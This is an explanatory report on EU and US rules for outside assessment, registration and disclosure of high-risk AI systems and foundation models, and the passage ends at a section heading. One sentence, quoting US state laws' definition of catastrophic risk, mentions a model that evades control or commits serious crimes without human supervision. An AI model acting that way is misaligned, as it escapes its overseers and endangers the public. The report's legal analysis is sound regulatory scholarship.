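# Third-party assessment and pre-release registration of high-risk AI systems and foundation models

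## What are outside assessment and registration, and what are they for?

Outside assessment is the examination of a product, or of the company behind it, by a body that neither built the product nor plans to buy it. Registration is the filing of facts about a product or company with a public authority, which keeps them on a list. Governments have long relied on both for products such as machinery and medical devices, and several now apply them to artificial intelligence. Some of their laws require a developer (the company that builds an AI system or model and puts it on the market) to file information, register or submit to an outside assessor before or soon after release.

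Much of the vocabulary of these laws comes from product safety. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, uses the same legal template as most EU rules for physical products, as Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues explain in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (2026). An ordinary product is therefore the simplest example of how the parts of these laws fit together.

### One product, from legal requirement to recall

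A company that wants to sell a new pacemaker in the EU must meet the general safety and performance requirements in the EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices. These requirements are broad, and most of the engineering detail is in harmonised standards, which are European technical standards whose references appear in the EU's Official Journal. If the company follows one of these standards, its device is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Where no adequate standard exists, the European Commission can write "common specifications", which companies must follow unless they can justify a solution that is at least as safe.

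The company then assembles its evidence for conformity assessment, the procedure that shows whether a product meets its legal requirements. The company must run a risk-management system and a quality-management system, evaluate the device clinically, and write technical documentation detailed enough for someone else to judge the device.

How much of the evidence an outsider checks depends on the risk. EU law sorts devices into four classes, and makers in the lowest class mostly declare conformity on their own. Pacemakers belong in the highest, along with heart valves and hip replacements, so the company has to apply to a notified body: an assessor that a member state has approved and reported to the Commission. The company may pick the notified body, but it may not apply to two at once, and it must disclose any earlier refusal, which makes it harder to shop around for a lenient one. The notified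 body audits the quality system and reviews the technical documentation. If satisfied, it issues a certificate for at most five years, which it can later restrict, suspend or withdraw. (A Commission proposal of December 2025 would end the fixed five-year cycle, according to Trevino, in *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*.)

The company can now sign a declaration of conformity and put the CE mark on its pacemaker. The mark is the company's own statement. The European Commission's *The ‘Blue Guide’ on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022) states that the manufacturer remains responsible for conformity whether or not an outsider took part. The guide also explains that the number beside some CE marks identifies a notified body involved in the production phase. If a CE mark has no number, it is possible that no outsider has examined the product.

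Once a device is on sale, national authorities take over with market surveillance. The company must report serious incidents and any statistically significant rise in lesser ones that could worsen the device's balance of benefit and risk. Inspectors may arrive unannounced. If they find an unacceptable risk, the authority can order the company to fix, withdraw or recall the device. A weak conformity assessment before sale matters less where surveillance is strong and a recall can reach the product.

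### Who does the checking

NIST, the US standards institute, classifies assessors by their role in the transaction. The first party is the supplier, such as an AI developer that runs evaluations (structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves) on its own model. The second party is the purchaser or user, such as a bank that tries out a credit-scoring tool before buying it. The third party is an independent body, such as a laboratory with no stake in the sale. Its independence is limited because it earns its living from assessments. NIST staff noted in a presentation on software security that third parties "do have a financial interest in the conformity assessment".

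Some sectoral EU product laws also allow an arrangement in between, in which a manufacturer uses an assessment body inside its own organisation. The body must do nothing but assess, be separate from design, production and sales, and prove its competence and impartiality through accreditation. The European Commission's reason is that only manufacturers may know how to test new and complex products. The same is often true of the most capable AI models, which is one of the main reasons it is hard to find outsiders who can assess them.

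Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a primer for NIST, say that a supplier's declaration, its own statement that a product meets requirements, generally suits cases where a failure would do little harm, where penalties are adequate, or where someone can get bad products off the market. Some AI products meet all three conditions. But a powerful model whose weights (the numbers that training produces) anyone can download is hard to remove from the market, because a recall can't reach the copies. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, also report that the public and other outsiders do not regard internal AI audits as credible, partly because companies seldom share the results.

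### Certificates, tests and permissions

Certification is an assessor's written statement that a product, process or company meets stated requirements. Accreditation is formal recognition that an assessor is competent to do a given kind of assessment. In the scheme that the reference site StandardsPortal describes, manufacturers and buyers may carry out tests but cannot certify or accredit. In the EU, private bodies do most of the assessing. Each country has a single national accreditation body, a non-profit public authority, which assesses and monitors the private bodies.

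In a further step, called notification, a notifying authority (the national authority that approves and monitors notified bodies) tells the Commission and the other member states that it has verified an assessor and designated it for work under a particular law. Jacobs and colleagues explain that most of the uses the AI Act lists as high-risk, including hiring and education, need only internal control, a conformity assessment that the developer carries out itself, rather than assessment by a notified body. *Notification*, a guidance page from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, describes the notification procedure well but wrongly states that every high-risk AI system must go through a notified body. Verma and colleagues make much the same mistake.

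People also confuse testing a model with auditing a company. A test measures some characteristic by a specified method and yields data. Red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make a model behave harmfully, is a kind of test. An audit examines records and other evidence to determine how far a company follows stated rules, including rules it wrote for itself. Neither can replace the other, because a developer with exemplary procedures may still release a dangerous model, and one without adequate procedures may release a harmless one.

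Both are also limited by what they cover. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot. A standard that covers the cord but not the heating element cannot provide confidence that the pot is electrically safe, however carefully the laboratory tests the cord. Readers of a report that a model "passed safety testing" likewise need to know what the testers left out.

Under registration, the authority receives information and need not reply, whereas under licensing, release is unlawful until the authority approves it. In the EU, new medicines need this kind of approval but medical devices do not. The European Commission's (2012) proposal to reform the older device rules described them as requiring a conformity assessment but no authorisation by a regulator, and the 2017 regulation kept that design. The practical gap is narrower, though, because a company cannot lawfully sell a pacemaker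 without a notified body's certificate, which gives a private assessor something close to a veto. Whether the most capable AI models should need a licence is disputed.

### Why a system is easier to certify than a foundation model

Under the European Union's device regulation, the certificate for a medical device such as a pacemaker covers its "intended purpose", which is the use that the manufacturer gives on the label, in the instructions, in its advertising and in the clinical evaluation. The device has to be safe when people use it for that purpose, and the manufacturer may not suggest uses that the conformity assessment did not cover.

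An AI system with a stated purpose fits this pattern fairly well. EU law counts a system as high-risk if it serves as a safety component of certain regulated products, or if it has one of a list of purposes such as hiring, credit scoring or biometrics. For a program that ranks job applications, an assessor can establish who the applicants are, what counts as a wrong ranking, how often the program gets one wrong and whether the errors fall more heavily on some groups than on others. The assessor can then compare the results with a limit set in advance. Carnahan and Phelps describe a standard for water pipes that works this way. Because everybody knows what a water pipe is for, the standard can set the pressure the pipe must withstand and a method of testing for it, and leave the material to the manufacturer.

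Nobody can give such a short answer for a foundation model, a model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. (The EU's term, "general-purpose AI model", means nearly the same thing.) It is often a component of other products, and one model may be part of the hiring program, a homework tutor and a programming assistant, made by three companies that its developer has never dealt with. No list of its uses is complete, so passing every test on a list does not show that the model is safe in general. Customers can also train it further or connect it to other software after the assessor has finished. Verma and colleagues add that the inner workings of large models are opaque, which makes it hard for an auditor to find out why a model did what it did.

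EU law therefore requires conformity assessment for high-risk systems but not for foundation models. Foundation model developers must instead document their models and, for the largest ones, run evaluations and notify the European Commission. An assessor can still do narrower, useful work on a foundation model, such as testing whether it gives real help to someone trying to build a weapon, or auditing whether its developer follows its own safety policy.

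Jacobs and colleagues, who work at Germany's accreditation body, object that the AI Act borrows its procedures for certifying AI in regulated products from the older laws on those products. For instance, an AI safety component in a machine counts as high-risk only if the machine already needed a third-party check, and the older rule that decides this did not account for the ways AI can fail. Their paper predates the AI Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the Act in July 2026.

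### Measuring models by training compute

If the uses of a foundation model are open-ended, a law needs some other way to pick out the models that deserve attention. Legislators settled on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, which engineers count in FLOP (floating-point operations). Developers can estimate it before training starts, with a simple rule of thumb:

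training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of text, often parts of words, that it processes in training. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter that training requires for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

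For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, the rule gives 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or about 6.3 × 10^24 operations. For a model with 400 billion parameters trained on the same data, it gives 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or about 3.6 × 10^25.

The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is capable enough to pose "systemic risk", and it places heavier duties on the developer. US state laws on frontier models set their threshold at 10^26. The smaller model is below both thresholds, at 63% of the EU figure. The larger one is at 3.6 times the EU threshold but just over a third of the US state threshold, so its developer would have additional duties under the AI Act but none as a frontier developer under California law. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens crosses the EU threshold at about 111 billion parameters and the US state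 threshold at about 1.1 trillion.

The rule is approximate. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token, and for those models only the active parameters belong in the formula. Compute also measures effort, and is only an indirect measure of danger, because a developer with better data or methods can get a more capable model from the same number of operations. The thresholds do reliably exempt the many smaller developers whose training runs fall far below them.

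### Three purposes

Governments use outside assessment and registration to inform themselves, to check what developers claim, and to stop unsafe releases. A register informs officials about which systems and models exist and whom to contact when one goes wrong. It costs little, but officials can't tell whether an entry is true without checking it. Outside tests and audits check developers' claims, and their value depends on how competent and independent the assessor is and how much access the developer gives it.

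An outside body can block a release only if it has the power to refuse approval beforehand, like an official who grants licences or an assessor whose certificate the law requires. A tester invited by the developer can warn and persuade, but cannot forbid the release. China's rules for generative AI services, in effect since August 2023, go further than most. Verma and colleagues describe security assessments and inspections under state authority for services with significant public influence. Other jurisdictions tend to rely more on disclosure and voluntary testing.

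| Regime | Main instruments |
|---|---|
| EU, high-risk AI systems | Conformity assessment by the developer or a notified body; registration in an EU database |
| EU, foundation models | Documentation; notice to the Commission and evaluations above 10^25 operations |
| US federal government | Voluntary testing before release |
| California | Public disclosure by developers of models above 10^26 operations |
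| New York | Public disclosure above the same line; large developers also file with a state office |
| China | Security assessment and filing for public-facing services that can influence opinion |
| United Kingdom | Voluntary testing by a government institute |

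## Which high-risk AI systems must pass an outside assessor in the EU?

Most high-risk AI systems in the EU, such as those for hiring, credit scoring and education, need only internal control, meaning that the provider assesses its own system. Outside assessors, called notified bodies, mainly assess biometric systems and AI in products, such as medical devices, that already needed outside assessment. Article 6 of the AI Act defines which systems are high-risk, and Article 43 sets out who assesses them. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the AI Omnibus, rewrote parts of both articles and postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 for uses listed in the Act and August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

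### Deciding whether a system is high-risk

A system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of its purpose. Annex I of the Act lists EU product laws. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product under one of those laws, or a safety component of such a product, and that law requires a third-party conformity assessment. Annex III lists the high-risk purposes, which fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

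Under Article 6(3), a developer can conclude that a system with a listed purpose is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task or improves work a person has already finished. Systems that profile people never qualify for this exemption. The developer must write down its reasoning before release and register the system, and authorities can ask for the reasoning, but no outsider has to approve it.

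The AI Omnibus narrowed the rules that make AI in products high-risk. A component now fulfils a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. Software that serves only convenience, efficiency or performance does not count, unless its failure would endanger people. In a lift, a program that decides whether the doors may close would count, but one that schedules stops to save energy normally would not. A product's third-party check no longer makes its AI high-risk if the check is required only for reasons other than health and safety, such as radio interference.

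Most of the AI Act no longer applies to machinery. The legislators moved machinery to Section B of Annex I, which already covered cars and aircraft and leaves almost everything to sector law. The Commission must now add AI requirements to the machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Jacobs and colleagues' objection to the older rule on machines still applies, because the new requirements will cover only AI that Article 6(1) already treats as high-risk.

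### Choosing the procedure

For every listed use except biometrics, Article 43(2) prescribes internal control under Annex VI. The developer may hire an auditor, but the auditor's opinion has no standing in the procedure. The AI Omnibus created codes that define what each notified body may assess, and among the listed uses these cover only the biometric ones: remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition.

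Whether a biometric system must go to a notified body depends on its developer's use of harmonised standards. A developer that has applied them in full, or has applied common specifications where those exist, may choose between internal control and a notified body. It must use a notified body if there are no standards or common specifications, if it applied a standard only in part, or if it did not apply available common specifications. If the Commission accepted a standard with a restriction, the developer must use a notified body for the restricted part.

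AI in products that remain in Section A of Annex I, such as toys, lifts, radio equipment and medical devices, goes through the product's own assessment procedure, which also covers the AI Act's requirements. This applies even if the system also has a listed purpose, so an emotion-recognition program that is legally a medical device goes through the medical device procedure.

Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it has followed harmonised standards, as EU toy law has long done. Under Recital 20 of the AI Omnibus, putting a high-risk AI system into the product does not remove that option. AI on the product side therefore does not always need assessment by a notified body, even though it is high-risk only where the product law requires a third-party assessment.

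Under the amended Article 43(3), however, the manufacturer may use the option only if it has also applied standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The same paragraph then provides that high-risk status "does not affect the choice of the conformity assessment procedure", which is hard to reconcile with that condition. The more natural reading is that the condition still applies, since it would otherwise have no effect. On that reading, manufacturers cannot use the option until the AI standards are complete.

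| System | Procedure | Notified body? |
|---|---|---|
| Listed use other than biometrics | Internal control (Annex VI) | No |
| Biometrics, standards fully applied | Developer chooses Annex VI or Annex VII | Optional |
| Biometrics, standards missing or partly applied | Annex VII | Yes |
| Product under Section A of Annex I | The product law's own procedure, plus the AI Act's requirements | Depends on the product law |
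| Machinery, cars, aircraft and others under Section B | Sector law | Depends on the sector law |

### Internal control: a CV-screening tool

Suppose a company sells software that reads job applications and ranks the applicants for a recruiter. Annex III lists both filtering applications and evaluating candidates. The exemption in Article 6(3) does not apply because the software profiles people by using personal data to predict how well they would do a job. The software is therefore high-risk, and the company must assess it itself, through internal control.

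Annex VI requires the company to make three checks. The company first verifies that its quality-management system meets Article 17, which requires written procedures for matters such as design, testing, data management and incident reporting. It then checks the technical documentation against Articles 8 to 15, which cover risk management, training data, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Finally, it checks that the way it developed the tool, and its plan for monitoring the tool after release, match the documentation.

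The company would check whether its training data represent the people who will apply, whether the tool wrongly rejects women or older applicants more often than others, and whether a recruiter can see why a candidate ranked low and overrule the result. The Act sets no maximum error rate, so the company picks its own measures and limits and decides whether it has met them.

If the company is satisfied, it signs the declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark, enters the tool in an EU database and starts selling. There is no certificate to expire. The company must keep the documentation for ten years in case an authority asks for it. An outsider may look at the tool for the first time after a complaint.

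An employer can also acquire these duties without writing any software. Under Article 25, a business that gives a general chatbot a high-risk purpose, such as ranking CVs, becomes the "provider" of a high-risk system and has to assess it. The AI Omnibus obliges the chatbot's original developer to help with documentation, known limitations and access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that its system is not to be turned into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use may be enough, and the employer would then have to assess a system it cannot inspect.

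### Face recognition and the unfinished standards

Suppose another company sells a system that compares the faces on a stadium's cameras with a list of banned visitors. Annex III lists this as remote biometric identification, assuming data-protection law permits the use. (It excludes verification, such as unlocking a phone with one's own face.) Whether the company needs a notified body therefore depends on the state of the harmonised standards.

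According to the European Commission, CEN and CENELEC, two of Europe's three recognised standards organisations, are responsible for writing the AI Act's standards and set up a joint committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. The work ran late, and in October 2025 the two organisations adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures to speed it up (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). According to a newsletter from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC, 2025), a draft that won the vote at the public enquiry stage could be published without the usual formal vote, and small groups of already active experts would finish the texts. The organisations had also stopped registering new AI projects unrelated to the Commission's request.

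The first result was EN 18286, on quality management, which CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents as the first standard in support of the Act. Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks regulation, dates its adoption to 12 July 2026. The Commission then cited it in the Official Journal, with effect from 14 October. The rest were still drafts in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards body. ("prEN" marks a draft.)

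| Subject in the AI Act | Standard | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management (Article 17) | EN 18286 | Cited, October 2026 |
| Risk management (Article 9) | prEN 18228 | Draft, July 2026 |
| Data quality and bias (Article 10) | prEN 18284 and prEN 18283 | Drafts, July 2026 |
| Logging, transparency, human oversight (Articles 12 to 14) | prEN 18229, parts 1 to 3 | Drafts, July 2026 |
| Accuracy of computer vision (Article 15) | prEN 18281 | Draft, July 2026 |
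| Cybersecurity (Article 15) | prEN 18282 | Draft, July 2026 |

EN 18286 does not exempt the stadium company from assessment by a notified body, because it covers quality management, which is in Article 17. To choose internal control instead, the company would also need standards for the requirements in Articles 8 to 15, or common specifications from the Commission in their place. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that the Commission proposed in October 2026 to clarify when it may use common specifications as a back-up, and to cut the average time for writing a European standard from six years to four.

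Compulsory outside assessment of biometric systems may be temporary. Once the full set of standards is published in the Official Journal, a face-recognition developer that follows them can assess itself. The committee drafting the standards therefore influences who needs an assessor as well as what the assessor checks.

The public can see little of how JTC 21 works. Someone complained to the European Ombudsman that the agendas and minutes of the committee and its working groups are not public. The Ombudsman called these issues significant because of the standards' legal status and because the standards may affect fundamental rights. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, has now asked the Commission to act, according to her office's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (27 November 2026).

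### What the notified body does

Under Annex VII, the stadium company applies to one notified body of its choice, as the maker of a pacemaker does. The company's application lists every AI system it develops under the same quality-management system and includes the documentation for each.

The notified body assesses whether the company's quality management procedures meet Article 17 and gives reasons for its decision. If the company later wants to change the approved procedures or add a system to the list, it must tell the notified body, which decides whether to reassess.

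The company applies separately for assessment of the face-recognition system itself. Its application includes a technical file that describes what the system is for, how it works, how the company trained and tested it, and how people supervise it. The notified body checks the file against the requirements in Articles 8 to 15.

Where relevant, the notified body gets full access to the training, validation and testing data it needs for its task, remotely if appropriate. For a face recognition system, an assessor can then check whether the company trained it on well-lit portraits but sold it for use on dim, crowded terraces, or whether some groups hardly appear in the data.

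The notified body can demand more evidence or further tests from the company. If the company's tests do not satisfy the notified body, it must carry out adequate tests itself, as appropriate. For example, it might run the system on footage the company has never seen and count how often the system flags an innocent visitor.

A notified body can access the trained model and its parameters only after it has exhausted every other reasonable way to verify compliance, found them insufficient and made a reasoned request. Trade-secret law still applies. Most assessments will probably end without anyone outside the company examining the model's internals.

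If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate with its conclusions and any conditions. If the body refuses a certificate, it must explain why. When the fault is in the training data, the company must retrain the system before applying again, which could cost far more than correcting a document.

**Surveillance.** The notified body then audits the company periodically and has access to the premises where design, development and testing take place. It may retest certified systems during these audits. Annex VII does not specify how often the audits happen.

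The company could not choose its assessor if it sold the system to the police or to immigration or asylum authorities. The market surveillance authority would act as the notified body instead. This would largely remove commercial pressure on the assessor, but the same authority would also have to investigate the system after approving it for sale, and might be reluctant to find that its own approval was wrong.

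Much of Annex VII also applies to AI in regulated products. The AI Omnibus lists the parts that a product's assessment must include: the review and surveillance of quality management, access to data and models, further tests, and the rule on retraining. Notified bodies already approved under a product law may do these assessments for now if they meet certain conditions, but they must apply for approval under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

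### Certificates, updates and systems that keep changing

A certificate lasts at most four years for a listed use and five for AI in a regulated product. The notified body can renew it after a reassessment, each time for up to the same length. If a system stops meeting the requirements and the developer does not correct it in time, the notified body must restrict, suspend or withdraw the certificate.

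Software can change a lot in four years, and any "substantial modification" requires a new conformity assessment, whether the original one was internal or external. Article 3, as reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's edition of the amended Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines this as a change after release that the developer did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed.

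The rule suits products that change rarely and visibly, but many AI systems change a little every month as developers retrain them on new data, and some continue to learn in use. For systems that continue to learn, Article 43(4) exempts changes that the developer determined in advance and described in the technical documentation, so a vaguer description can exempt more changes.

Suppose the CV-screening tool wrongly rejected 5% of suitable applicants when its developer assessed it, and the documentation allows each monthly update to raise that figure by up to half a percentage point over the previous version. After twelve updates the figure could reach 11% without triggering a new assessment, because every change was planned and none was a substantial modification. The developer would still have a duty to keep the tool compliant. If the documentation instead capped the figure at 6%, the third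 half-point increase would exceed the cap. A notified body can insist on a fixed cap, but under internal control the developer decides how much change to allow.

Changes are even harder to plan for when a tool is built on another company's foundation model. When that company replaces the model, the rankings may shift for every applicant, and the tool's developer may not know beforehand what will change. A plan that covered all "new versions of the underlying model" would allow almost any change, but if the plan covered only one version, the tool would need a new assessment whenever the supplier made a change that affected compliance.

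The assessment route also determines who decides whether a change is substantial. Under Annex VII, the developer must report any intended change that could affect compliance or the system's purpose, and the notified body decides whether the change requires a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. Under internal control, the developer makes this decision alone.

### Why the EU postponed the rules

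The original Act would have applied these rules to listed uses from 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027. The AI Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Article 43 is already formally in force, but nobody has to follow it yet because the provisions that make a system high-risk and oblige its developer to assess it are not yet in force.

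The European Parliament and Council give two main reasons in the recitals for postponing the date. Standards, common specifications and guidance were late, which left developers without a settled way to show that they complied. Member states were also late in setting up their authorities and the national arrangements for conformity assessment. The legislators believed that keeping the old date would have raised costs by more than they could justify.

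The Commission's proposal of November 2025 would have tied the start of the rules to when the standards were ready, with the two new dates as the latest possible start dates. The legislators chose fixed dates instead, so developers can plan, but the rules will apply in December 2027 even if JTC 21 has not finished the standards. In that case, CV-screening tools would go through internal control without an agreed benchmark, and face recognition systems would have to be assessed by notified bodies, assuming enough of them exist by then.

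The delay also enlarges an exemption for systems already on the market. A system on sale before the relevant date is exempt from the rules until its design changes significantly, which a recital in the original Act treats as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. The AI Omnibus clarifies that one lawfully sold unit exempts every later unit of the same type and model. If the stadium company makes its first sale in November 2027, it can keep selling the same system without a certificate in 2028 and beyond. This gives developers a reason to release early and then avoid improving the design. However, developers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

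### When the Commission is responsible for the assessment

The Commission is responsible for the pre-release assessment of a small group of systems. Recital 35 of the AI Omnibus states this aim, and the new Article 75(1e) makes it law. The provision applies to systems under the exclusive supervision of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees AI. With some exceptions, these are systems whose developer (or another company in the same group) also built the underlying foundation model, and systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine.

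An AI system built on its developer's own foundation model comes under Article 75(1e) only if it is high-risk and Article 43 requires a third-party assessment. Few systems qualify, because hiring and credit systems need only internal control and this category excludes AI in regulated products. Those that do are mainly biometric systems, such as a program that infers shoppers' emotions from video.

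The operative text requires the Commission to entrust the testing to notified bodies, which act on its behalf and which the developer pays directly. The Commission can immediately withdraw the task from a notified body that performs it badly. Because developers apply to the Commission, they apparently cannot choose their own assessor, which removes one of the main opportunities to look for a lenient one. The arrangement will affect few systems for now, but it could matter more if the EU extended third-party assessment to other uses.

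### The dispute over self-assessment

Critics have objected since the Commission's first draft that the Act relies too much on developers' own judgment. In a 2021 joint opinion, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor asked for third-party assessment of high-risk AI in general. They argued that nobody yet fully understood the risks, and that outside checks would strengthen confidence in the systems. Verma and colleagues found that the public does not regard internal AI audits as credible, which supports the argument about confidence. The Act adds to the concern by letting the developer of a hiring tool judge, without an outsider's agreement, whether the tool is high-risk, whether it complies and whether a later change requires a new assessment.

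The legislators explain in recital 125 of the original Act why they limited third-party assessment "at least in an initial phase". Existing certifiers have their experience in product safety, and hiring or credit systems pose different kinds of risk. A laboratory that tests pressure vessels has no special skill in deciding whether a ranking of job applicants is fair. Compulsory certificates would also have created a queue at notified bodies that barely existed. Developers that use internal control can still be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, if they break the rules (smaller companies face lower limits).

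The argument about capacity is strong, and the delays that led to the AI Omnibus support it. But the same delays weaken the argument about fines. Self-assessment protects people only if somebody checks some of the results afterwards, and the authorities that would do this are among the national authorities running late. The people affected are also badly placed to report problems. The owner of a faulty lift usually notices the fault, but a rejected applicant rarely learns that a program ranked her low, let alone that it ranks other women low too.

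The EU can require outside assessment for more high-risk systems without a new law. Article 43(6) allows the Commission to extend the Annex VII assessment, or parts of it, to the other listed uses by delegated act, which takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects. The Commission must consider how well internal control has prevented harm and whether notified bodies have the capacity for more work. Evidence on internal control will be scarce until well after December 2027.

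## What must developers of foundation models disclose before release?

In the EU, the developer of a foundation model must publish a summary of its training data, give technical information to companies that build on the model, and keep fuller documentation ready for the authorities. California requires developers of frontier models (those trained with more than 10^26 operations) to publish a report on each model when they release it, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027. The largest companies must also publish their safety policy.

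None of these laws requires a third-party certificate for the model itself. Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act set out the EU's duties for foundation models, and they give notified bodies no role in the amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduces.

### Which developers are covered

The EU duties apply to anyone who places a foundation model on the EU market, wherever they are based. A developer based elsewhere must first appoint a representative in the EU, who verifies that the documentation exists and keeps a copy for ten years. Developers of open models, meaning those with a free licence and public weights, architecture and usage information, do not have to prepare documentation for authorities or customers. They must still publish the training-data summary, and they lose the exemption if the model poses systemic risk.

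These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

The Act leaves much of the detail to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary set of commitments. Developers can show compliance by relying on the code if they sign it, but otherwise must demonstrate it to the Commission by other adequate means. The code's Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, and the Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if more than 10^25 operations were used in training.

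The US state laws cover fewer companies. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a "frontier developer" is a developer that has trained or started to train a frontier model. It becomes a "large frontier developer", with more duties, if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York and Illinois use the same two thresholds.

The compute total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after the original training run. If a company uses 8 × 10^25 operations for the original run and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the model is a frontier model. But a start-up that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model is probably not a frontier developer, because the California and New York definitions depend on how much computing power "the person has used".

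### Training data

A summary of training content is the only document that every foundation model developer in the EU must make public. The developer must complete the European Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2025) before placing the model on the market. The summary covers data from every stage of training, whether or not the data are under copyright.

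The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires different levels of detail for different data sources. The developer must name large public datasets but can describe private ones in general terms unless they are already publicly known. It doesn't have to say much about data it licensed, since the rightsholders are parties to the contract. It must also disclose whether it trained on its users' data, and name any model on the market whose outputs it trained on.

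For text and images scraped from the web, the developer lists the top 10% of domain names, ranked by how much content it took from each. Smaller companies list the top 5% or the top 1,000. A developer that scraped 20 million domains would list 2 million, but a photographer's website with 40 pictures may well not be among them. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that the developer tell the photographer on request whether the model learned from her pictures. The AI Office can check that the developer has completed the template correctly, but will not investigate whether the developer used a particular work.

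The developer must also keep more detailed documentation, which it gives to the AI Office or a national authority only on request. Under Annex XI of the AI Act, this documentation must cover where the data came from, how the developer obtained, selected and filtered them, how many data points there were, and how the developer looked for unsuitable sources and bias. Companies that build on the model receive a shorter account under Annex XII, covering the type and origin of the data and how the developer curated them.

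The three state laws on frontier models do not require disclosure of training data. A separate California law requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data online.

### Training compute

Annex XI also requires the developer to record the training compute, the training time and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. The developer must give this information to the authorities on request. Annex XII entitles customers to the architecture and the number of parameters, but not the training compute.

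The public receives neither figure. The training-data summary gives the amount of data only as one of three very broad ranges, so even a customer who knows the number of parameters can only roughly estimate compute, using the formula of six operations per parameter per token.

The state laws do not require a compute figure either, but a developer that publishes a report under one of them reveals that it passed 10^26 operations. Outsiders can't easily check whether a company just below a threshold has counted correctly, since the company does the counting and keeps the records.

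### Evaluation and red-teaming results

Foundation model developers in the EU must include their evaluation results in the documentation they keep for the authorities, unless they have the open-model exemption. For models with systemic risk, the documentation must also describe the evaluation methods and any red-teaming. Signatories of the code also send the AI Office a Model Report on what they tested, what they found and why they decided to release the model.

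If a developer tests whether its model can help a novice make a dangerous pathogen, for example, its Model Report must describe the tasks, the scoring, the methods used to draw out the model's full capabilities, and, where applicable, how the scores compare with those of people. The report must also compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers have drawn out the model's full capabilities. For each relevant evaluation, the developer must attach at least five random samples of the testers' inputs and the model's outputs, so that it cannot choose only the reassuring ones. The AI Office can ask for more samples.

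The developer must give the AI Office access to the report by the time it places the model on the market. If the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer may submit the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it submits an interim version without delay. The interim version must justify the release but need not contain the test results, so officials may first see those results three weeks after the public starts using the model.

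Annex XII does not list evaluation results, although Article 53 requires developers to give customers enough information to understand a model's capabilities and limitations. A company that builds a CV-screening tool on a foundation model therefore has no explicit right to see how the model performed in bias tests.

Under the code, signatories must also publish a summary of the Model Report, with high-level descriptions of the risk assessment and safeguards, but only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. They don't have to publish one if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a model that meets the code's criteria for a safe reference model.

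In the three states, the main duty is to publish. When a large frontier developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. The laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human supervision, or a model that evades control. The report need not include a test showing that the model ranks women below equally qualified men.

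A frontier developer below the revenue threshold doesn't have to publish any test results. Its report contains only the developer's website and a means of contact, the model's release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, the model's intended uses, and any general restrictions on use.

A developer can have outsiders test a model before publishing anything, because giving a model to an outside tester does not count as deployment. Using a model only inside the company does not require a transparency report either. Instead, large developers must send a state office summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The public cannot obtain these summaries through freedom-of-information requests.

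### Safeguards and the decision to release

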